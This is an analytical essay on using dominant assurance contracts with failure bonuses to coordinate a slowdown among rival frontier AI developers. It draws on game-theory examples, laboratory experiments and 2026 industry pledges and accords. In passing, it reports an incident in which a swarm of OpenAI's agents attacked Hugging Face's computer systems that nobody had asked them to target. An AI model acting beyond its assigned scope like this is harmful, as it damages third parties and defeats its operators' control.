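With 10,001 people, the sponsor collects less than half a percent of what the good is worth. If the sponsor could exclude people who didn't pay, it could charge $50, sell to half the group and take in about $250,000.

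Changing the bonus doesn't help, because for a given cutoff a higher bonus only allows a higher price. But the sponsor's income would grow in proportion to N again if everyone valued the good at no less than some positive amount. For example, if everyone valued it at between $100 and $200, the sponsor could require all of them to sign at $99, and each person would know that the contract depended on her.

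There are few frontier AI developers, so the square root matters much less for them than for a city raising money from its residents. But the sponsor still doesn't know what each developer would accept.

### What contributors believe

Contributors may not know whether a project is good, and the offer of a bonus can give them evidence about its quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, model investors who each get a private hint about a project. Suppose the hint is right 60% of the time, a good project returns 1, a bad one loses 1, and a safe investment returns 0.5. If everyone with a favourable hint invested, good and bad projects would both get funded. An investor with a favourable hint could then expect a return of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than the safe investment's 0.5. In one of their examples with these numbers, nobody invests, even though good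 projects are worth funding.

A bonus can fix this because it costs more to promise when the project is bad. Fewer investors get favourable hints about a bad project, so it is more likely to miss its threshold and the entrepreneur is more likely to have to pay the bonus. In the model, entrepreneurs with good projects always offer the bonus and those with bad ones offer it only sometimes. The experiment found a difference in the same direction, with entrepreneurs offering bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones. Investors backed projects with a bonus at more than three times the rate of those without.

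Beliefs about other contributors also matter, and they change during a campaign. Cason and colleagues prove that early contributions shouldn't affect the chance of success if people care only about their payoffs and how much is left to raise, because a refundable contribution isn't yet spent and makes the person who gave it less willing to give more. But early money mattered a great deal in the experiment. Campaigns without a bonus that went on to succeed had raised 209 on average by the halfway point, compared with 129 for those that failed. The likely reason is that many people give if they see others giving. Cason and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the share of such people in laboratory public goods games at 62%.

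The bonus gives people who expect the contract to fail a reason to sign, whether or not they want the project. Suppose ten people must all sign for the project to go ahead, at $80 each, and those who sign get a $5 bonus if anyone refuses. Suppose also that the project would cost one of them $50 on top of her $80 payment. Signing costs her $130 if the other nine sign and earns her $5 if they don't. She should sign if she thinks the chance that all nine will sign is below about 4%.

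Two such opponents could each sign, counting on the other to refuse. If the other eight signed too, the project would go ahead. If it was worth $100 to each of those eight, its total value after subtracting the opponents' losses would be $700, less than its $800 cost. The same commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* expects some people to pledge only for the bonus, then feel cheated or even sabotage the contract when it succeeds.

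*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* proposes a remedy for each problem. One design lets opponents pay toward rejecting a project, so they don't have to pretend to support it. Another rewards people for reporting how likely they think success is, and in equilibrium more optimistic people contribute more.

### Small stakes, money up front and no rivals

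The stakes in these experiments were small. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one real dollar in the 2021 experiment, so a group was trying to raise $6, and a failed campaign could cost the sponsor at most about $1.20 in bonuses. Students went home with $26.25 on average. At an event recorded by Foresight Institute, Tabarrok noted that the students had real money at stake but gave up almost nothing else, since they were already in the laboratory. A company that signs a contract to slow down gives up projects, staff time and perhaps customers. A bonus that is large compared with a student's contribution of about 60 cents might be trivial compared with those losses.

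Nobody in the crowdfunding experiments could sign and then break the contract. The computer held the contributions and collected them once the total reached the target, and the Rhode Island donors had to mail a cheque for the full amount. The experiments therefore test whether people will sign, but provide no evidence on whether they will keep a promise that takes months to carry out and that others can't easily check.

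The subjects also weren't competing with one another. A student who gave nothing kept her money but took nothing from the other nine, and contributing didn't put them at a disadvantage to her in the next round. The landowners in the holdout experiment could gain by refusing while others sold, but even they weren't trying to put their neighbours out of business.

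## Does the mechanism still work when the signers are rival AI developers?

If the contract takes effect only when all four rival developers sign, a small failure bonus is enough to get them to sign, as long as each would rather slow down together than race. The mechanism can fail if the contract takes effect while a rival keeps racing, or if one of the developers prefers the race.

### Restraint instead of money

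People who fund a streetlight hand over cash, but a developer that signs a contract to slow down promises to leave chips idle or hold back a model, perhaps for months, which it can't fulfill on the day it signs. The contract also has to define that promise. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

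The sponsor of a streetlight can choose a price that people are willing to pay. A developer that agrees to slow down bears whatever loss results, and the sponsor can reduce that loss only by paying the developer. The signers also give the sponsor no money to cover its own costs.

Unlike a donor, who gives up the same $80 whoever else gives, a developer that slows down loses much more if a rival carries on. In a statement reported by Quartz (2026), Anthropic warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

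There are also very few signers, which keeps the total bonus small and makes a unanimity threshold more realistic than it would be in a town of thousands, where somebody would surely refuse. But under a unanimity threshold, every developer knows it has a veto.

Finally, some developers may not want the contract to succeed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence. In some cases, the leading state fears a catastrophe enough to pause, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A contract that binds both would give the trailing state a different choice, between both pausing and both racing, and it would refuse to sign if it preferred the race.

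### When all four must sign

Suppose there are four developers. Each gets 0 if they all race and 10 if they all slow down. If one races while the other three slow down, the racer gets 15 and the others get −5 each. These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, extended to four players. A sponsor offers a contract that takes effect only if all four sign. If it doesn't take effect, the sponsor pays each signer a failure bonus of 1.

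The numbers are illustrative, and neither the example nor its results come from a published paper. The results assume that signers keep their word and that everyone races if the contract fails.

| Number of others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than three** | 1 | 0 |
| **All three** | 10 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy, as in the earlier ten-person example. All four sign, and the sponsor pays nothing.

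The payoffs of 15 and −5 don't appear in the table because the contract never binds three developers while the fourth races. A developer would prefer to race alone, but refusing to sign doesn't give it that chance. The result is therefore the same whether racing alone is worth 6, as in the stag hunt, or 1,000. It depends on each developer preferring the joint slowdown to the race.

Each of the four developers can sign or refuse, which makes 16 possible combinations. Without the bonus, the 11 combinations with two or more refusals would all be equilibria in which the contract fails. None of them is an equilibrium once the bonus is added.

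### When three signatures are enough

A sponsor who worries that one stubborn developer will block the contract might lower the threshold from four signers to three. If only three sign, they have to slow down while the fourth races.

| Number of others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **None or one** | 1 | 0 |
| **Two** | −5 | 0 |
| **Three** | 10 | 15 |

A developer now wants to sign only if it expects the contract to fail. If two others have signed, its signature would bind the three of them to slow down while the fourth raced, so it refuses. If three others have signed, it can race alone and get 15.

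If no developer randomizes, exactly two sign in equilibrium. Each signer collects the bonus of 1 and would get 0 by refusing. Either of the other two would go from 0 to −5 by becoming the third signer. With fewer than two signers, a developer could gain by signing for the bonus, and with three or four, a signer could gain by dropping out. The contract therefore fails, and the sponsor pays a total of 2. The same thing happens in Tabarrok's contract when the price exceeds the value of the good.

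Raising the failure bonus doesn't help, because the third signer would make the contract take effect and so wouldn't receive the bonus. The contract would also fail without a bonus, but the sponsor would pay nothing.

The lower threshold takes only two developers out of the prisoner's dilemma. Once they have signed, the other two face the original two-player game, with the same payoffs.

If the developers can't tell who will sign, each might sign with the same probability. In that equilibrium, each developer has about a 26% chance of signing, and the contract takes effect about 6% of the time. When it does take effect, one developer is nearly always still racing.

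A threshold of three works better if slowing down is worthwhile even if one rival doesn't sign, perhaps because that rival is far behind. Suppose each of three signers gets 2 instead of −5. A developer that sees two others sign then wants to be the third, and the equilibria have exactly three signers. The contract takes effect, although each developer would rather be the one that stays out.

### Doubt about the last signature

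Now suppose that racing alone is worth 6, as in the stag hunt, instead of 15, and that three signers again get −5 each if the fourth races. Only one number in the table changes. If the three others sign, a developer gets 10 by signing and 6 by refusing, so it signs.

All four developers signing is now an equilibrium, but only two signing is still an equilibrium. The other two would each go from 0 to 10 if they both signed, but neither would gain by signing if the other refused.

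Suppose a developer thinks that each of its three rivals will sign with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is below about 29%, the developer should sign, because the contract will probably fail and pay it the bonus. If the probability is above about 78%, it should sign because all four will probably slow down. Between those two figures, it should refuse despite the bonus.

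If developers merely doubt one another, signing in public, one at a time, would solve this problem. Once three developers have signed, the fourth signs too, because 10 is more than 6. The third can predict this, so it signs once two others have. By the same reasoning, the first two also sign. But public signing doesn't help if the last developer would rather race. If racing alone is worth 15, the fourth developer refuses even after three have signed. The third can predict this, so it refuses too, and the first two sign only to collect the bonus.

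The sponsor could also offer a different payment, such as 6 to each signer if the contract takes effect with only three signatures. The third signer then gets −5 + 6, or 1, even if the fourth developer refuses. If racing alone is worth 6, signing is now dominant, all four sign, and the sponsor pays nothing. If racing alone is worth 15, the fourth still refuses, and the sponsor owes the other three a total of 18.

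If racing alone is worth 15, the sponsor would have to offer each signer more than 5 whenever the contract takes effect to make signing dominant. The third signer would then gain even if a rival stayed out, and the fourth would get more than 15 by signing. But all four would sign, so the sponsor would pay more than 20 in total.

### What groups of four did in the laboratory

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compared the two thresholds without a failure bonus. They put 196 students in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every student had 20 units to keep or put into a common pot, and each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every student in the group. Before deciding, students could join an agreement that forced its members to put in all 20 units.

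If all four joined, each earned 32. If three joined and the fourth gave nothing, the three earned 24 each and the fourth earned 44. If nobody gave anything, each earned 20.

| Number who had to join | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds in which all four joined | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four** | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| **Three** | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| **Four, or three on a second attempt** | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

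The differences in how often groups reached an agreement could be due to chance, but contributions were significantly lower when three members were enough. The lower threshold made it easier for a group to succeed with one member missing, but it also made each member less likely to join. Students were also less likely to join on the first attempt if they knew that three would be enough on the second attempt.

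The payoffs in the experiment favored the lower threshold more than those in the example with four developers. Three students who went ahead without the fourth still earned 4 more than if nobody had given anything, while three developers would lose 5 each. But even when an agreement required all four students, so that joining could never leave them worse off than refusing, they failed to reach one in 43% of rounds. A failure bonus is meant to prevent such failures.

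### A developer that prefers the race

Suppose that, under the contract that requires all four signatures, one developer, D, would lose 3 from a joint slowdown, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or expects to win the race. The other three would still gain 10 each, and signing is still dominant for them.

D expects the others to sign, so it compares a payoff of −3 from signing with 0 from refusing. It refuses, the contract fails, and the sponsor pays the other three a total of 3. A larger failure bonus would increase the sponsor's payment without changing D's decision, because D's signature would make the contract succeed and signers collect the bonus only if it fails.

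D would sign only if its success payment were more than 3. If the sponsor promises it 4, D has a net gain of 1 when all four slow down, and signing becomes dominant for D as well. The slowdown would still be worthwhile for the group, because the other three gain 30 in total and D loses 3 before the payment.

The failure bonus removes doubt about whether others will sign, but it can't win over a developer that prefers racing, because that developer is better off when the contract fails. A success payment makes the slowdown more attractive. Doubt would still be a problem, though, because a developer that expects the contract to fail doesn't expect to receive the payment. A sponsor facing both problems would need both payments.

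In theory, the sponsor never pays a failure bonus that works, but it owes a success payment every time the contract takes effect. Developers that would gain from a slowdown also have a reason to pretend that they would lose. If the sponsor can't tell which developer is D and has to offer all four the same amount, its bill rises from just over 3 to just over 12.

More generally, Reischmann (2015) points out in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* that if a public good would make some people worse off, no mechanism can guarantee that everyone gains unless it moves money between people.

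*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* lets opponents pay toward rejection, but this wouldn't help if every developer has to sign for the contract to take effect. D could block the contract for free by not signing, so it would have no reason to pay for a rejection.

### Signing in the hope of failure

Now suppose two developers, C and D, would each lose 3 from a joint slowdown. The other two sign as before, so the outcome depends on C and D. C's payoff comes first in each cell.

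| | D signs | D refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **C signs** | −3, −3 | 1, 0 |
| **C refuses** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

C should sign and collect the bonus if it expects D to refuse, but refuse if it expects D to sign. Without randomizing, there are two equilibria. In each, one developer signs and the other blocks the contract by refusing, though both would rather be the signer.

If C and D can't tell which of them will refuse, they may randomize. Let r be the probability that D refuses. C's expected payoff is r × 1 − (1 − r) × 3 from signing and 0 from refusing. These are equal when r is 3/4, and the same calculation applies to D. Each therefore signs with a probability of 1/4, and both sign one time in sixteen. When both sign, the contract takes effect even though two of its four signers were counting on it to fail.

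A larger bonus makes the contract more likely to take effect, because it makes signing a more attractive gamble. With a bonus of 3, C and D each sign half the time, so the contract takes effect a quarter of the time. With a bonus of 9, it takes effect 56% of the time.

With the original bonus of 1, accidental success also becomes more likely as more developers prefer the race. A developer that would lose 3 if the contract succeeded is willing to randomize between signing and refusing when there is a one-in-four chance that all the others will sign. With more such developers, each must be more likely to sign to keep that chance at one in four.

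| Developers that would lose 3 | Chance that each of them signs | Chance that the contract takes effect | Total gain to the four if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 0% | 0% | 27 |
| **Two** | 25% | 6% | 14 |
| **Three** | 50% | 13% | 1 |
| **Four** | 63% | 16% | −12 |

In the bottom row, every developer would be worse off if they all slowed down, but about one time in six they all sign anyway. So even if every developer signs, that doesn't prove they all want the slowdown. Those that signed hoping the contract would fail would also have the most reason to break it.

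Signing one at a time in public would prevent these accidents. The last developer that prefers the race would refuse to sign because its signature would complete the contract. The others could predict this, so they would sign and collect the bonus.

### How the level of danger changes the result

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how the contract's effect depends on the risk of disaster. Two safe players earn 59 each, and two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. If only one player is safe, that player earns 5.4 and the other earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster.

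The table adds a contract that binds both players to the safe option if both sign, with a small failure bonus.

| Risk of disaster from racing | What the players prefer | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 13%** | Both racing is better than both being safe | Each player wants it to fail |
| **13% to 51%** | Both being safe is better, but racing against a safe player is better still | Signing is dominant, but each is tempted to break the contract |
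| **51% to 92%** | Each wants to do what the other does | Signing is dominant, and neither is tempted to break it if the other complies |
| **Above 92%** | Each prefers to be safe whatever the other does | It isn't needed |

The exact percentages are specific to this game and are a poor guide to the real risk at which developers would sign. But the order should hold more widely. A failure bonus is the wrong tool when racing seems fairly safe, and no tool is needed when racing seems extremely dangerous.

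Fudenberg and Koh explain why there is a range in between. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and pacing means advancing no faster than that. In one example, this speed is half the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. Racing together is therefore better for both if it adds less than 0.5 to the rate at which disaster strikes.

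A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, because it loses all the growth that its own extra progress would have brought, which is 0.5 × 2, or 1. It will therefore slow down only if the added disaster rate is above 1. If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to pace alone.

Within this range, a firm can lose little by trying to slow down. In an example with an added disaster rate of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. Its expected profit is only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout, but that loss is still enough to deter it if it is sure that the rival will race.

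Fudenberg and Koh also prove that, as long as the danger has an upper limit that isn't too high, two firms that start level can keep pacing permanently if and only if each prefers pacing together to racing together. Neither firm breaks away because the other would respond by racing forever. How much a firm would gain by racing alone doesn't matter here, because its rival would see the breakaway immediately.

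### When a plain conditional pledge would do as well

A conditional pledge is a public promise to act if others do the same, with no payment if they don't. Suppose each of the four developers pledges to slow down if all the others make the same pledge. Nobody can end up slowing down alone, and if all four prefer the joint slowdown, everyone pledging is an equilibrium. The pledge works as well as the dominant assurance contract if the developers expect one another to join, or if they join whenever it can't hurt them.

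It may do worse if a failed pledge harms the developer that made it. Investors might conclude that the company lacks ambition, for example, or employees might leave for a rival. If a developer loses 1 from a failed pledge, pledging is worthwhile when the chance that all three others will pledge is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it loses 5, that chance must exceed a third, so each of the others has to pledge with a probability of about 69%. A failure bonus larger than the loss would make pledging worthwhile however unlikely the others are to pledge.

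Secrecy is another way to protect signers if a contract fails. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) describes contracts that keep endorsements private until enough people have signed to make publishing them safe, so nobody is exposed by signing a contract that fails. But *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) shows that signing is then never worse than abstaining, but not always better. If nobody can safely be the first to join, everyone abstaining is still an equilibrium. Secrecy would also prevent developers from encouraging one another by signing in public.

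In Reischmann's mechanism, each person names the smallest number of contributors at which she is willing to contribute, and the mechanism selects the largest group whose conditions are all met. A developer could use it to insist that all four developers take part. If three developers instead offered to slow down with only three, the fourth could race and leave them with −5 each. Reischmann calls such offers exploitable.

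There is good evidence that such pledges can work without a bonus. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), 195 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, a player could keep 10 points or give them up so that every member of the group earned 6. In some groups, players had to choose unconditionally, while in others they could make their contribution depend on how many others contributed.

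Contributions were similar at first, but in the last ten rounds people with conditional pledges contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for those without. In other groups, each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the contributions, and only that member knew whether this had happened. Members who did benefit contributed 81% of the time with conditional pledges and 53% without.

In every round, the players could see everyone's earlier conditions and change their own, so they had time to learn. Developers could also revise their pledges as they watched one another, but they might not have 20 attempts before the race became dangerous. A player who didn't contribute was also less of a threat than a developer who didn't sign would be. If four of the five players contributed, those four earned 24 points each, compared with 10 if nobody did. A failure bonus is most useful when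 there is only time for one serious attempt, failure would hurt those who sign, and each developer expects the others to refuse.

Under either arrangement, each developer's promise to slow down has to depend on the other three making the same promise, so that all four can start on the same day. If it depended on the other three having already slowed down, each developer would wait for the others and none would start, even if all four were sincere.

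## What have people proposed that AI developers and their staff sign?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to pay AI developers who sign an agreement if too few developers join. As of December 2026, the existing efforts are promises, petitions, company policies, and an accord that six companies signed together at the White House. Several make one developer's restraint depend on its rivals' restraint, as an assurance contract does, but few specify how many rivals have to join.

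### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise doesn't depend on anyone else signing. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and if every company considers itself the most careful, as Felstead suggests they might, none of them has to help another.

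In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for all key developers to take part, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't act quickly. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* reports that more than 30,000 people signed and that the labs ignored the request. Most of the signers weren't training AI systems themselves. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

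Amodei (2026) now favors a slowdown, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares doing that research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and notifies the others, who stop similar work too. They resume once they have adequate safety measures.

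The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree with one another in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The second and third versions are contracts between rivals, but a test result triggers the pause, whereas an assurance contract takes effect when enough parties sign. Developers would still have to decide how many signatures would make the agreement worthwhile.

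Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for the principle, but saying what labs in general should do is easier than stopping one's own project while a rival continues.

Companies were also beginning to make if-then commitments. These are promises to add protections if a model gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until the protections are ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. Twelve had done so when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies for the paper.

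The conditions in these policies usually concern the company's own model. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An assurance contract works in the opposite direction, since it would commit OpenAI to safeguards if enough other developers committed too.

Campaigners have started to ask AI developers for conditional promises. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit publicly to holding back frontier models if the other major developers did the same.

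### Conditional offers and a staff petition

A May 2026 proposal asked researchers, not companies, to pledge to stop capability work, which makes models more powerful, if enough of their peers pledged the same. It has the form of an assurance contract because the pledge takes effect only when enough people have made it.

Unlike their employers, researchers number in the thousands, so no single person can block the pledge, but few can expect their own signature to decide whether it succeeds. A researcher who signs openly may also lose an employer's trust even if the pledge fails. A failure bonus could compensate for that, and it would cost far less than compensating a company. But a lab could replace researchers who stopped work, so the pledge would slow development only if enough of the hardest-to-replace researchers signed it.

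Anthropic made the best-known conditional offer in June, in an essay published by its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company wrote that it expected that it would slow or temporarily halt its work if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

"We expect that we would" is a prediction, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic didn't name the developers it had in mind or say how much any of them would have to slow down. According to Quartz, it wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Nobody could yet do this checking, so the condition could not be met even if every rival had been willing. Anthropic planned to work on the problem with others, but The Philadelphia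 Inquirer (2026) noted that the company gave no specifics.

The day before, OpenAI had taken a different position, arguing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. If OpenAI meant this strictly, it would have a reason to refuse any private contract between labs, however large the bonus.

At the end of July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names on the first Thursday. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder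 Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies.

Signing did not commit anyone to stop anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees this as a reasonable first step, because a person can want the option of slowing down without wanting to use it yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he writes that he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down until that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

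The petition's request for tools is its most useful part for a contract, because the condition Anthropic set in June could never be met without a way to verify a slowdown.

### September's essay and the White House Accord

On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm than the one in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The pacing he proposed would give developers enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that it was, without halting training altogether.

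His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in this order. First, each developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

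The essay committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders observe its work, not to any particular speed. A table in Vonk (2026), *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, likewise separates this one commitment from two requests.

Its rivals responded within hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz notes that they had not yet agreed on what oversight, or even "slow", would mean.

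If the labs are in a stag hunt, these replies could matter. In the earlier example with two developers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 56% likely to do the same, and a public endorsement from B might raise A's estimate. But B could endorse a slowdown just as easily if it planned to race while A slowed, so an endorsement with no date or speed gives A little evidence about whether B would slow down.

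Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and that Washington called the whole thing a hoax. Yet on September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting.

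*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signers agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by company boards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the agreement as morally binding. It created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

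Rival developers joined the accord together, as they had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. This is some evidence that they can all sign on the same day if someone with enough authority invites them, so that none has to go first. But they were agreeing to audits, which are much less of a burden than a delay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that strongly preferred to keep racing could have signed without giving up much.

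### What Anthropic did alone in November

Amodei went further in a second essay on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose safety measures had not kept up with its capabilities.

The law would also include a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

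Anthropic adopted a shorter version without waiting for a law or its rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

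Parekh lists other measures, including moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work and pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei presents the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much delay this would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays, all very uncertain.

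| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait after each new model** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait after each new model** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are for waits that continue throughout the period in which AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in training pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay might still hurt Anthropic a good deal. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

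The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of models before losing control. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. His main objection is that Anthropic wants the longer wait but won't adopt it until its competitors have to.

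Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believes developers can build AI safely. In June, Anthropic had expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. The two positions are compatible if he means only that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone, or that nobody should pause for long. But a sponsor would be unwise to assume that Anthropic would still sign a contract for a complete halt, even one that bound every rival.

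According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI responded by supporting guardrails too. That fits its view in June that governments should set the rules. OpenAI has also proposed a new measure of how capable a model is, and Parekh says Amodei gave it credit for this. A contract with a waiting period would need a measure like this, because developers would have to agree on which models were capable enough to require a wait.

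### The charge that the offers cost nothing

Critics dismissed Anthropic's offer soon after the Anthropic Institute's essay appeared. The Executive Brief quotes one who called it an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO", the company's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in November.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar charge in September. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", which means using regulation to protect established companies.

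A developer can make a conditional offer without losing anything. Suppose it would lose 3 from a joint slowdown, as developer D would in the earlier example, but gains publicity worth 0.5 by offering to join one. If it would have to keep its word, the offer is worthwhile whenever the chance that its conditions are met is below one in six. A developer that sincerely wanted the slowdown would make the same offer, so outsiders can't tell from the offer whether a developer is sincere.

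But this alone is a weak objection, since any assurance contract is meant to leave its signers no worse off if it fails. It matters more whether a signer might have to keep its promise. Developer D takes a real risk when it signs a contract that lists the other parties and defines what each must do, because they might all sign. Anthropic took much less risk in June. It hadn't listed the rivals it needed or appointed anyone to judge whether they had complied, so nobody could have shown that its condition had been met.

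In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (November 2026), Geoffrey Irving argues that even a sincere company might find a conditional promise hard to act on, because it would have to change course based on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why. Companies don't usually make decisions that way, he says, so he denies that a conditional pause is always easier to get than a unilateral one.

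Irving would have one lab stop its capability research first, on terms it chose, and move the staff to alignment and products. The lab would invite others to join, and would resume training if they didn't. It might not lose much by trying this. Take the earlier table for two developers, in which slowing down alone is worth −5, slowing down together is worth 10 and racing together is worth 0. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over time, and A stops alone for the first tenth of the period. A loses 0.5 in that time. If B then joins, A gets 9 over the rest of the period, so stopping first is worthwhile if the chance of B joining is above about 6%.

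The plan could work even if the payoff from racing alone is 15, because B can't keep racing alone for long. Once A is ready to resume, B has to choose between slowing down together and racing together. It would choose to slow down if it expected A to notice and respond to any later breach. But with four developers, B might hesitate because it doubted that C and D would join. A contract that takes effect only when all four sign would remove that risk, and A would not have to go first.

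Other critics think a company should not make its restraint conditional at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the premise that people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and the blogger Scott Alexander had argued against making it the main strategy. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's order of preference, which puts a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment second.

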